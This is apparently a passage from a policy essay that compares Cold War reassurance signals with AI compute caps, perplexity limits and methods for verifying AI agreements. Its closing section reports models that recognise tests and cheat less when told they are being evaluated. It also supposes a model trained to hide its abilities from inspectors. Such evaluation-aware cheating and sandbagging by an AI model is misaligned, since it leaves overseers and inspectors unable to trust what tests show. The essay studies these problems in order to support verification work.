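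The troop cuts announced that December support Bowen's theory better, since the Soviet general staff had wanted to keep those forces for bargaining. Bowen judges that American officials assessed the cuts correctly. His support for the theory also comes from nine Soviet attempts at reassurance over more than thirty years, including the 1970s arms talks and the Austrian State Treaty of 1955, under which Soviet troops left Austria. He judges the American assessment correct in five of the nine cases and incorrect in four, so he can compare moves that American officials read well with moves they misread. Nobody can make that comparison properly with the Gorbachev years alone.

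### Afghanistan as evidence of intent

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 had badly damaged American trust, and sceptics like Kemp were treating the war as a test of Gorbachev's sincerity. A withdrawal would therefore meet a test they had already set, which few of his other moves did. It was also easy to confirm, because more than 100,000 troops could not leave the country unnoticed.

Leaving Afghanistan was weaker evidence of peaceful intentions than starting the war had been of hostile ones. After nearly nine years without victory, many greedy governments would also have left to stop losing soldiers and money. The withdrawal showed that Moscow no longer thought this war worth fighting, but did not show whether it would fight an easier one. Moscow's acceptance of the Eastern European revolutions in 1989 was more revealing, because the Soviet army already had large forces there and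 had crushed earlier revolts.

### 1989: the new president hesitates

When George H. W. Bush took office in January 1989, most of this evidence was already available. Sakharov had been free for two years, the party had approved elections, missiles were being destroyed under inspection, and the last Soviet troops were about to leave Afghanistan. Yet relations slowed while the new administration reviewed its policy. This pause is hard to explain if the evidence simply accumulated until "Washington" was convinced.

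The personal explanation accounts for the pause fairly well. Reagan's trust in Gorbachev did not pass automatically to Bush, even though Bush had already met him, or to advisers such as Brent Scowcroft who had been more sceptical from the start. Haas's finding is also consistent with the pause, because the reforms promised in 1988 did not yet have much institutional protection. In March 1989 Soviet citizens voted in the first competitive national elections in decades, and that autumn Bush said that "the world will be a better place if perestroika succeeds". He also made more than a dozen proposals for cooperation, including easing trade restrictions.

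But the events of the same months also fit Kydd's account. Half of the promised tank divisions had left Eastern Europe by September, Poland had a government led by non-communists, and Moscow had not intervened. It is also hard to date when an American leader came to believe that Soviet institutions would protect liberal values. If a historian infers that belief from the leader's friendlier policy, the two are bound to match, so Haas's explanation depends on evidence from what leaders said about Soviet politics at the time.

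A government's policy is an unreliable guide to its beliefs. Walsh points out that the Bush administration was willing to restructure NATO to reassure Moscow but offered very little economic aid. It blocked Democrats in Congress who wanted to give more. If distrust had been the only obstacle, its decline should have made both kinds of cooperation easier. Bush could believe that Gorbachev was sincere and still not want to pay for his reforms. A sender that looks only at what it gets in return may therefore underestimate how much it has reassured the other side.

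Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, examines Soviet trust in foreign leaders by asking why Gorbachev accepted a united Germany inside NATO but would not settle the dispute with Japan over the Kurile Islands, where less seemed to be at stake. Forsberg finds that Soviet leaders had come to trust their German counterparts but not the Japanese. The comparison is useful because Gorbachev faced both questions at about the same time. It helps explain what Moscow was willing to give up, but it can't show what convinced Washington.

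American encouragement may also have contributed to Soviet trust. In early 1987 Shultz discussed economic reform at length with Gorbachev, and Thatcher wrote to Reagan that it was in the West's interest to encourage him. Goldfien and colleagues treat this encouragement as a signal in its own right. It was fairly weak evidence of good intentions, since even a hostile West would have welcomed reforms that might weaken the Soviet system, but Gorbachev later wrote warmly of Thatcher's interest in his reforms.

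The timing is good evidence that domestic change started the process among officials who dealt directly with Moscow, but it doesn't show that domestic change alone would have been enough. Kemp wanted to see movement in Afghanistan, and Bush's advisers wanted to see what happened to the tanks. Most plausibly, reform at home made the foreign concessions harder to dismiss as tricks, and the concessions gave sceptics less reason to dismiss the reforms.

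### The Soviet moves compared

The table rates four of the moves on the five features of a believable concession. The ratings are rough judgements of how the moves compare with each other.

| | Test moratorium, 1985–87 | INF Treaty, 1987 | Afghanistan, 1988–89 | Troop and tank cuts, announced 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low: Moscow had just finished a busy series of tests | Medium to high: it gave up new missiles, but removed a threat to its own cities | Medium: it lost influence, but escaped a costly war | Medium overall, high for the assault units |
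| Asymmetry | High: the United States kept testing | Medium: more than two Soviet missiles for each American one, but both gave up the whole class | High: no matching American withdrawal | High: no matching cuts required |
| Irreversibility | Low: Moscow could resume at any time | High for the missiles, lower for the treaty | Medium: a return was possible but expensive | Medium: units take time to rebuild, but Moscow kept many tanks |
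| Verifiability | Medium: large tests were easy to detect, small ones were not | High: inspectors watched the destruction | High: the departure was plain to see | Medium: analysts saw units leave but could not tell what the remaining army would become |
| Consistency with change at home | Low: it began before the main reforms | Medium to high: glasnost was under way | High: it overlapped with the political reforms of 1988 | High: it followed the party conference |
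| American reception | Washington refused to join, and Kydd found little effect on opinion | The Senate approved it, and Kydd saw it as a turning point | Kydd counted it among the acts that changed minds | Bush wanted time and Scowcroft saw rhetoric, but intelligence analysts later judged the withdrawal real |

The moratorium scored lowest on the five features and was the least persuasive, as we would expect if those features matter. But it scored low on cost, irreversibility and consistency with change at home, so we can't tell from its failure which of these mattered most. It also came first, when Gorbachev had been in power for only a few months, and the later moves may have persuaded more people partly because they followed a longer record of cooperation. The moratorium scored high only on asymmetry, so one-sidedness was not enough by itself.

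Four moves by one leader are too few to separate the effects of five features, even if the features had occurred in more varied combinations. To learn whether Americans would have believed the INF Treaty without glasnost, we would need a case in which the Soviet Union destroyed its missiles in front of inspectors but kept Sakharov in exile, and that never happened.

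## Limits on computing power as a signal

A government that wanted to imitate Gorbachev's troop cuts in AI would probably start with chips. They are expensive, outsiders can try to count them, and a promise to use fewer of them sounds much like a promise to withdraw tanks. But a compute cap can mean at least three things:

- A run cap limits how much arithmetic may go into any one training run.
- A stock cap limits how many chips a developer or a country may hold.
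- A growth cap limits how fast training runs or stocks of chips may increase.

A run cap leaves the sender the most freedom. Under a run cap of 10²⁶ operations, a country with a million modern chips could still complete more than a hundred maximum-size runs a year. It could also use the chips to operate models it had already trained, or to conduct the many small experiments that help researchers find better training methods. A stock cap restricts all three uses. A growth cap preserves today's ranking, because a country with five times as many chips as its rival still has five times as many if both stocks grow by the same percentage.

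### The size of current runs and stocks

Leading models need less compute than outsiders had assumed. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had used less than 10²⁶ operations for most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026). The largest runs probably exceed that figure. In a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov supposed that Claude Fable 5.0 might have needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and he guessed 1.5 × 10²⁷ for the larger model that Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027. These outside estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

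Public figures for whole countries are even less reliable. In early 2025, the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters that the research group Epoch AI had identified, and China had about 15%. Epoch AI had identified only a minority of the world's clusters, and both countries have built many more since, so the implied American lead of five to one is only a rough guide.

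### Turning a cap into chips and days

Suppose two governments agree that no training run may exceed 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, an older chip that engineers still use as a common unit, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second when it works with 16-bit numbers. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume they reach 40% of that speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one chip does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, and the cap comes to

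10²⁶ / (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days.

A developer with 50,000 H100s would reach the cap in 58 days, and one with 10,000 would take more than nine months. A secret cluster of 1,000 would need almost eight years, so small-scale cheating looks hopeless.

The conversion depends on the precision of the arithmetic. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and Nesov puts the ratio at 4.4 for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. An inspector who counted H100s and assumed 16-bit arithmetic could therefore underestimate a cluster's output by half.

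The two governments would also have to define a training run. Developers can train a finished model further, and Nesov thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, probably do. If each stage counted as a new run, a developer could exceed any limit per run by training a model in stages.

### How better algorithms loosen a cap

A rival cares about a model's capability, which a cap on operations limits only indirectly, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation. Nesov guesses that methods which became available in 2026 made each operation about three times as productive. If efficiency tripled every year, matching a model trained with 10²⁶ operations today would take a third as many operations next year and a ninth as many the year after. The table shows how long different clusters would take to train such a model.

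| H100 chips | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 58 days | 19 days | 6 days | 2 days |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 96 days | 32 days | 11 days |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 2.6 years | 322 days | 107 days |

Within three years, the secret cluster that is hopeless today could do the same job in less than four months. Developers who obeyed the cap would also have moved far ahead, because a run of 10²⁶ operations would then achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁷ today. That figure is well beyond Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next large model.

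The two governments would have to lower the ceiling by two thirds every year to hold capability constant. They would also need to know the true rate of algorithmic improvement, which developers keep secret. This secrecy seriously weakens the cap as a signal, because only the sender knows how good its methods are. A greedy state that had just found a much better algorithm would have a strong reason to propose strict limits on compute. A stock cap partly addresses this problem by leaving fewer chips for the experiments that produce new algorithms, while a run cap barely affects those experiments.

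### What an American cap would cost

The United States could announce a cap of 10²⁶ operations per training run and lose little. Most of this year's Claude models would have stayed within it. The cap would rule out the largest planned models, but American companies would keep their finished models, their training methods and most of the world's chips. If China accepted the same cap, its developers could not use a larger run to catch up.

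Chinese officials could therefore object, as American officials did to Gorbachev's test moratorium, that the other side was stopping just after finishing what it wanted to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50% of security-seeking governments in America's position would announce such a cap and 35% of greedy ones would. The likelihood ratio is about 1.4, so a Chinese observer who initially saw a 20% chance that America was security-seeking should raise that only to 26%.

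A stock cap could be far more revealing, because a greedy American government would hate to accept one. If both countries agreed to hold no more chips than China has now, and the United States had five times as many as China, it would give up four fifths of its chips while China gave up none. The INF Treaty was much less lopsided, with the Soviet Union giving up 2.2 missiles for every American one.

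Unfortunately, a security-seeking state would also hate limits on computing power. Soviet leaders could withdraw river-crossing units without weakening their defences much, but chips can't be separated into offensive and defensive ones. The same cluster can search for software flaws to exploit or repair, and Bessent already describes the American lead as a defence against cyberattacks. Officials who fear that China could break the deal and gain a decisive strategic advantage would need to be very sure of Chinese intentions before agreeing to it. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) use his answer in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* to show how doubts about a rival's compliance can block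 a deal that both sides want.

A temporary growth cap looks more promising. If the United States added no chips for a year while China's stock grew by 50%, an American lead of five to one would shrink to about 3.3 to one. At that rate, China would need four years to catch up. The United States would give up part of a surplus, as the Soviet Union did in Europe, and a greedy government racing for dominance would find the lost year painful. The margin may be less safe than it looks, because the American lead in models is much smaller than the lead in chips.

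American companies' losses on idle chips would add less to the signal than their size suggests, because both types of government would incur them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, also point out that sums which seem enormous now could look trivial to a country whose economy powerful AI had transformed. An aggressive government might pay them and wait. They call this the power shift problem. Their paper concerns promises not to use powerful AI against other countries' survival, and leaves aside promises not to build it. A compute cap avoids some of the problem, because a country that can't train a system can't misuse it, but only while the cap prevents the training.

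An American cap on computing power would also be inconsistent with Trump's reluctance to add guardrails and his administration's new chip restrictions. A cap announced by the administration might surprise Beijing, but Chinese officials would have little reason to expect it to last. Legislation that also restricted American companies at home would be harder for them to dismiss.

### What a Chinese cap would prove under export controls

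The same cap would be little evidence of restraint if Beijing proposed it while export controls already kept Chinese developers below it. Beijing would be about as likely to make the offer whether or not it intended restraint, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. American officials could fairly compare the offer with Khrushchev's cut of soldiers he no longer needed.

Anthropic's disclosure makes a Chinese cap on training runs somewhat more informative as a signal. When outsiders believed that leading models needed far more compute than they do, a Chinese promise to keep runs below 10²⁶ operations could look like a promise to accept what the chip shortage already imposed. But 50,000 H100s can do 10²⁶ operations in two months, and a large Chinese company might be able to assemble that much compute from domestic, imported and rented chips. If so, a cap of 10²⁶ or lower would rule out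 runs that China could otherwise do. American analysts would need good estimates of China's chip stock to know whether this was the case.

Those estimates are hard to get partly because of the export controls. A Chinese company that has smuggled chips or rents them through an intermediary has good reason to hide them, and a government that declared its full stock would show Washington where to tighten the rules. A security-seeking China might refuse to declare its chips for this reason alone. Secrecy about American stocks is harder to justify, since no foreign government is trying to cut off the supply.

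China could offer more convincing evidence by giving up compute it could have had. If Washington relaxed its export controls and Beijing still chose not to buy the chips, that would be a real sacrifice, though American officials might suspect Beijing of protecting its own chipmakers from competition. A cap on China's compute growth that also covered domestically made chips would address this suspicion, because a greedy government trying to escape foreign control would want those chips most. Such a cap would also change China's industrial policy, whereas capping training runs while rapidly expanding chip production would look like a plan to wait.

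The controls therefore have a drawback that their supporters rarely have to consider. By limiting how much compute China has, Washington also limits how much a peaceful China could volunteer to give up as one way of showing that it is peaceful. The controls may well be worth it, because they also limit what a hostile China can do.

### Idle chips and destroyed missiles

Nobody could reassemble the SS-20s that Soviet crews blew up, but a government that switches off its chips can switch them on again. A country with a million idle H100s could in principle finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in three days and one of 10²⁷ in a month. Coordinating so many chips would be difficult, and the developer would still have to refine and test the model. But even a rival that discovered the breach on the first day could not build a comparable stock of chips within a month.

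The sudden advance could be even larger than one would expect from the number of idle chips alone. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, write that almost every plan for slowing AI builds up an overhang, progress that developers have made possible but have not yet used. Under a compute cap, researchers would keep finding better algorithms while the chips sat idle. A developer that left the agreement could use both at once and return to something close to the capability it would have reached without a cap. Larsen and colleagues still think a delay can be worthwhile, because it allows time for safety work and governments may lift the limits gradually. But a suspicious rival would have more reason to fear cheating each year the agreement held, because the growing overhang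 would make cheating more tempting.

Idle chips lose value because newer models outperform them after a few years, so a government that leaves its chips unused takes a loss it can't recover. It could also crush the chips under inspection, as the two sides crushed missile launchers. But a country with working chip factories, or with money and a willing supplier, could replace them, just as the factory at Votkinsk could have replaced the SS-20s. A government could also put its chips in escrow abroad, which would make them slower to get back without destroying anything useful.

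A cap on the growth of computing power is harder to reverse than a promise to leave existing chips unused. A country can switch idle chips back on, but data centres, power stations and chip factories take years to build, and a government that skipped a year of construction could not make it up in a few weeks. This is another reason to prefer a growth cap, although a cap would not affect the models a country had already trained or what its researchers had learned from them.

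### Treaty proposals that rest on compute

Researchers have proposed compute limits for several years, usually to prevent dangerous AI rather than to reassure a rival. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) called for hard limits on the computation used to train and to run neural networks. Limits on running models matter because a country that cannot train a better model might still gain a great deal by running many more copies of an existing one.

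Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse proposed in 2025 that the chips themselves enforce the limits. Each chip would contain a secure processor that could keep the chip out of any training run above an agreed size, and would stop working if someone tampered with it. An agreed number of countries would have to approve any change to the rules, so no government could secretly relax them for itself. Countries that agreed not to develop the most advanced models might get subsidised access to other countries' systems in return.

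Compute has been called the part of AI most like uranium, because a few suppliers make the chips and outsiders can trace and count them. But nuclear inspectors can estimate how long a country would need to make a bomb and time their visits accordingly, while nobody can predict AI progress well enough to do the same. Chips with built-in limits would help because they would block a forbidden run instead of revealing it afterwards. A government that accepted them would give up the option to cheat quickly, which would be much better evidence of restraint than a promise to leave ordinary chips idle. However, the design would have to work on a very large scale, and older chips without these limits would remain in use.

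Plan A, a more recent proposal for an international agreement, relies on monitoring every cluster large enough to matter. As backslashN describes it, this would make it safe to publish new algorithms, because nobody outside the monitored clusters would have enough compute to use them. Publication would also prevent any country from building a secret advantage in efficiency. But the plan works only while dangerous models need more compute than a cheater can hide. Based on Anthropic's figures, backslashN fears that this period is almost over, and another commenter in the same discussion concludes that a pause could not last as long as the plan assumes.

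Nesov is less pessimistic because the compute that matters is the amount needed for the most dangerous capabilities. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a cheater would still need 10²⁶ operations to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can't do that today, though the table above suggests how soon it might. A compute treaty signed now could gain a few years, but it would need a falling ceiling or limits on something other than compute.

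### Capping capability instead

A cap on what models can do would not loosen as training became more efficient. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed one on 30 November 2026 in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, say who would check compliance, or explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

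Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). It applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text, or token, in a very large collection. The test gives the model text it has not seen and records the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. Averaging −log p over all the tokens gives the loss, and

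perplexity = e^(loss).

If the model gave one token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, its perplexity over the two would be 4, meaning that it was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so the cap would be a minimum perplexity that developers agreed to stay above or at.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but saw three problems with basing a limit on loss. One is that loss doesn't measure what models learn after pretraining, during reinforcement learning, when developers reward them for solving problems well. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, yet scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version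 of an index that combines many capability tests. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them but scored only 137. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. A perplexity cap could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

Evidence from other developers' models supports this objection, though less dramatically. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. If that held for the leading companies, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress, and might slow it less if developers then put all their effort into later stages of training.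 Kaplan's examples may also make the measure look worse than it now is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly advanced between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but has improved greatly since GPT-5.3, so a cap might restrain developers more today than it would have in 2024.

Kaplan's second objection matters most for reassurance. A developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, and 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his view that this would cost almost nothing. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never uses the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity becomes infinite the first time a Z appears in the test, yet the model could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch this trick, but subtler ones could be hard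 to tell from ordinary design choices. To detect those, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities.

A limit that a greedy state can appear to obey while giving up almost nothing is very poor evidence of that state's intentions. The need for such intrusive audits also removes one of the main attractions of perplexity, which is that it looks like a single number two rivals could compare. Each company currently measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily create a shared test, and they support a perplexity limit as part of a larger set of measures. It would be harder to arrange a test that both American and Chinese companies trusted.

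Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. He would add three measures: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what a rival fears. But capability tests are easy to fail on purpose, and governments would have to agree on what a score means. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no available scale measures AI capability in equal steps, as a thermometer does for temperature. Two governments could therefore agree on a number and still disagree about how much either had given up.

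The exchange of figures may be a better model for reassurance than the cap. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would give competitors a clearer picture of its progress. Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and wrote that he was "responding in kind". This fits Osgood's pattern of a small unilateral step followed by a voluntary reply. However, both companies are American, and neither gave up any capability.

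## Opening training runs to inspection

Outsiders had to take the loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 largely on trust. A government that wanted to give its rival more certainty could let foreign inspectors examine how its developers train their models. Inspection would make a compute cap more credible, and the offer itself might reassure the rival, as Soviet acceptance of inspectors did in 1986.

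### What inspectors would have to confirm

Inspectors would need to confirm that the AI systems a country declares are what it says they are, and that it has no undeclared ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split each of these claims into two tasks. For declared systems, inspectors must check that the developer trained the model as it reported, and that the model follows the agreed rules. For undeclared systems, they must check that known data centres aren't doing secret work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre.

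A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a false training record but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the government would hide a data centre, and the system as a whole would have about a 20% chance of catching the cheating.

Research on these checks is young. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* traces it to a paper published a month before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that governments could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. That may be too slow. A secret cluster of 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years today for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. If training efficiency tripled every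 year, the same cluster could produce an equally capable model in about 12 days after five years.

### Finding the chips

A chip registry would record each advanced chip's owner and location from manufacture until destruction. Inspectors would visit data centres and look for a random sample of the listed chips. If the list is complete, the sample can be small. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in just over nine months. Inspectors who looked for 300 chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

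Registries and visits need little new technology, but existing chips are a problem because manufacturers have already sold millions of them and smugglers have moved some. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could trace many of these chips after the fact. A country that makes its own chips could also leave a production line off the registry, so inspectors would have to watch the factories too.

Satellites and electricity records could help to find undeclared data centres. With cooling and other equipment, an H100 chip draws very roughly 1.4 kilowatts. A cluster of 50,000 would need about 70 megawatts, and analysts might notice the power lines, the construction or the heat. A cluster of 1,000 would be harder to spot because it would need only about 1.4 megawatts, which an ordinary factory could use.

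These methods are available now, but Baker and colleagues rate satellite images as only a supplement, because a government could put its chips underground or inside a building that looks like something else. It could also spread a training run over many small sites. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to do this with little loss of efficiency, in which case inspectors would have to monitor small data centres as well as large ones. Hiding chips still risks exposure. A government that built a data centre under the sea, for example, would probably need to hire one of the few companies that know how, and each contractor adds people who might talk.

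### Checking what the chips are doing

Counting chips does not show what they are used for. A nuclear inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that computations leave no physical traces. Inspectors would have to observe the chips while the computations were running, or ask the developer for records and test whether those records were true.

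Power meters are one way to observe training runs. Sensors would record how much electricity the chips drew, and perhaps their temperature and electromagnetic emissions. Inspectors would compare the readings with what the declared work should have required. A data centre that used far more power than its declared training run needed was probably doing something else as well. Simple readings can help distinguish training a model from running one, but the more detailed comparison with declared work still needs research, because inspectors must know how efficiently each kind of work can run.

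Even good meters leave a margin of error, which matters more as stocks of chips grow. If inspectors could account for all but 5% of the work on 50,000 H100s, a cheat could hide the work of 2,500 chips, which would need more than three years to do 10²⁶ operations. With the same margin in a country with a million H100s, a cheat could hide the work of 50,000 and finish in two months. The hidden work would be scattered across many data centres, so the cheat would depend on the same advances in distributed training. Baker and colleagues note that small margins might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices.

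Network taps would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, so that inspectors could check whether it matched the declared training run. The most thorough taps would capture everything the chips exchanged, but engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre to fit them. Taps placed further from the chips would be easier to install but would capture less. Harack and colleagues think that developers could build simple monitoring devices in several months of focused work, using older chip factories that both sides could watch. They are less sure how long installing them everywhere would take.

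The chips could also keep their own logs. Secure boot, already common in computer hardware, lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could issue signed certificates recording which code and data produced a model. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has used it in a pilot with Anthropic to run safety tests confidentially.

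Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for this to work between rival states. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Some chip flaws are permanent, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Harack and colleagues see more promise in the confidential computing features that chips already have, though they too want researchers to test how well these withstand very sophisticated attacks. The sceptical view seems safer for an agreement between Washington and Beijing, since either government could put much more effort into breaking a chip than a student.

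### Re-running part of a training run

Inspectors could test a developer's records by repeating some of the training. During a training run, the developer would save a copy of the model weights at regular intervals. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random, rerun the training from the saved weights with the declared data and code, and check that the result roughly matched the next saved copy. They could not expect an exact match, because large clusters do not always produce identical results.

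If the developer divided its run into 1,000 intervals and lied about 20 of them, inspectors who repeated 50 would have about a 64% chance of catching at least one false interval. Those who repeated 150 would have about a 96% chance. These figures assume that inspectors would recognise every false interval they repeated, but a developer may be able to construct a sequence of weights that passes the check without having done the declared training. Researchers have devised further tests against some of these tricks, but Baker and colleagues list the problem as unsolved.

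Repeating the work also takes a lot of computing power. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, repeating 5% would occupy 2,500 H100s for 58 days, and both governments would have to trust the cluster that did it. Inspectors would also learn nothing about chips outside the declared run, so they would need to combine this method with power meters or network taps.

### Chips that enforce the rules

Some researchers would rather have chips that enforce the rules themselves. The most developed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, the kind of chip with built-in limits that Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse advocate. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues introduced the design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a series of reports for the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*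 (2025), Petrie and Aarne describe a "guarantee processor" that checks the work and a secure enclosure that holds the hardware.

For instance, the guarantee processor could stop a training run until the model had passed an agreed safety test. It would check compliance locally, so the chip would not have to send a rival any details of its work. Similar enclosures have protected cryptographic hardware for more than 20 years, but the complete system is still a proposal. Harack and colleagues expect that any new feature inside AI chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's compute.

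A simpler design, offline licensing, would make each chip stop or slow down unless it regularly received a new licence. Whoever issued the licences could then cripple the other country's AI industry. Chinese officials would have good reason to refuse such a chip if Americans had designed it, whatever China's intentions were. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspected country could issue its own licences while the inspectors watched, so that inspectors would know about every licence granted but could not refuse one.

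### People who might talk

Interviews and whistleblower programmes are the most readily available methods. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. A project of that size would be hard to keep secret. If 200 people knew about a violation, and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would do so. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see some of what their employer has declared and regularly meet inspectors in person, so that a government could not easily stop them from speaking.

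A state that planned to cheat would choose loyal people and watch them closely, so the true chance would be lower. The chance would also fall as AI systems took over more of the engineering and fewer people needed to know the secret. If only 20 people knew, the same calculation gives 18%.

### How inspection can harm the inspected country

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Baker and colleagues draw on, identified a trade-off between transparency and security that can prevent arms control. A country will limit its weapons only if it can see that its rival is doing the same. But the information that proves a country's compliance may also help its rival attack or compete. Suppose one side needs 20 inspections a year to feel safe. They can make a deal if the other side can tolerate 30, but not if it can tolerate only 10, even if both want the limit.

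In AI, the harm from inspection depends heavily on what inspectors see. The location of a data centre is sensitive because an enemy could bomb or sabotage it, but Washington and Moscow managed to exchange the locations of their missile bases. Model weights are much more dangerous to share because an inspector who copied them would have the finished model, whereas inspectors could not take a Soviet missile home.

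Guards could search inspectors for disks, but they could not erase what an inspector remembered about a training method, and the most valuable methods may be short enough to remember. Suppose that American developers had a method that tripled what they got from each operation, and that Chinese developers learned it from an inspection. An American lead of five to one in chips would then be worth only about 1.7 to one. In the earlier example of a growth cap, a year without new American chips reduced that lead only to 3.3 to one. One leaked idea could therefore reduce the American lead more than a year of restraint would.

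Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre to reduce this harm. The two governments would build and guard it together. While a developer trained a model, the developer's hardware would produce cryptographic commitments, short strings of characters that depend on the data but don't reveal it. The developer would later bring the data to the neutral site. A computer there would check the data against the strings, run the inspectors' tests and release only the results. The developer's secrets and the content of the tests would stay inside, so the developer could not prepare for the tests.

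Baker and colleagues describe how two rivals might share such a building. The inspectors would supply and protect the computers, while the inspected country would control the room around them, block radio signals and search everyone who left. If the computers output only "pass" or "fail", very little information could leak. But inspectors who receive an unexpected "fail" will want to look further, and each answer they get reveals more.

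Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. That may prove right, but in 2025 Harack and colleagues still listed a plan for the neutral data centre as needing research. Scher and Thiergart (2024) emphasise in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments need not wait for ideal technology, because physical inspections and other access can often take its place. Such access can detect violations, but it worsens the trade-off between verification and secrecy, because people who walk through data centres and question engineers will learn more than a sealed computer would release.

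In the meantime, showing inspectors training records a year late could help, because competitors would learn only older methods. But inspectors would also discover violations a year late, which would be little use to a government that feared a rival would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

### Models that recognise tests

After inspectors confirm which model a developer trained, they may still need to find out what it can do and how it behaves. They would usually test it, but the most capable models now often suspect they are being tested.

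A model may suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it would elsewhere. Anthropic therefore looked in its models' internal activity for signs that awareness of a test had affected their behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the company found such signs in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

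A small experiment on the related model Fable 5.2 suggests that the change can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%, so inspectors who saw only that figure would have underestimated the problem by a factor of almost five. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. The figures come from one task, and peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

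INF inspectors did not face this problem, because measuring a missile does not change its length. A dishonest government could deliberately make the problem worse by training a model to hide its abilities whenever it detected an inspection. The government could then hand over the right weights and still mislead inspectors.

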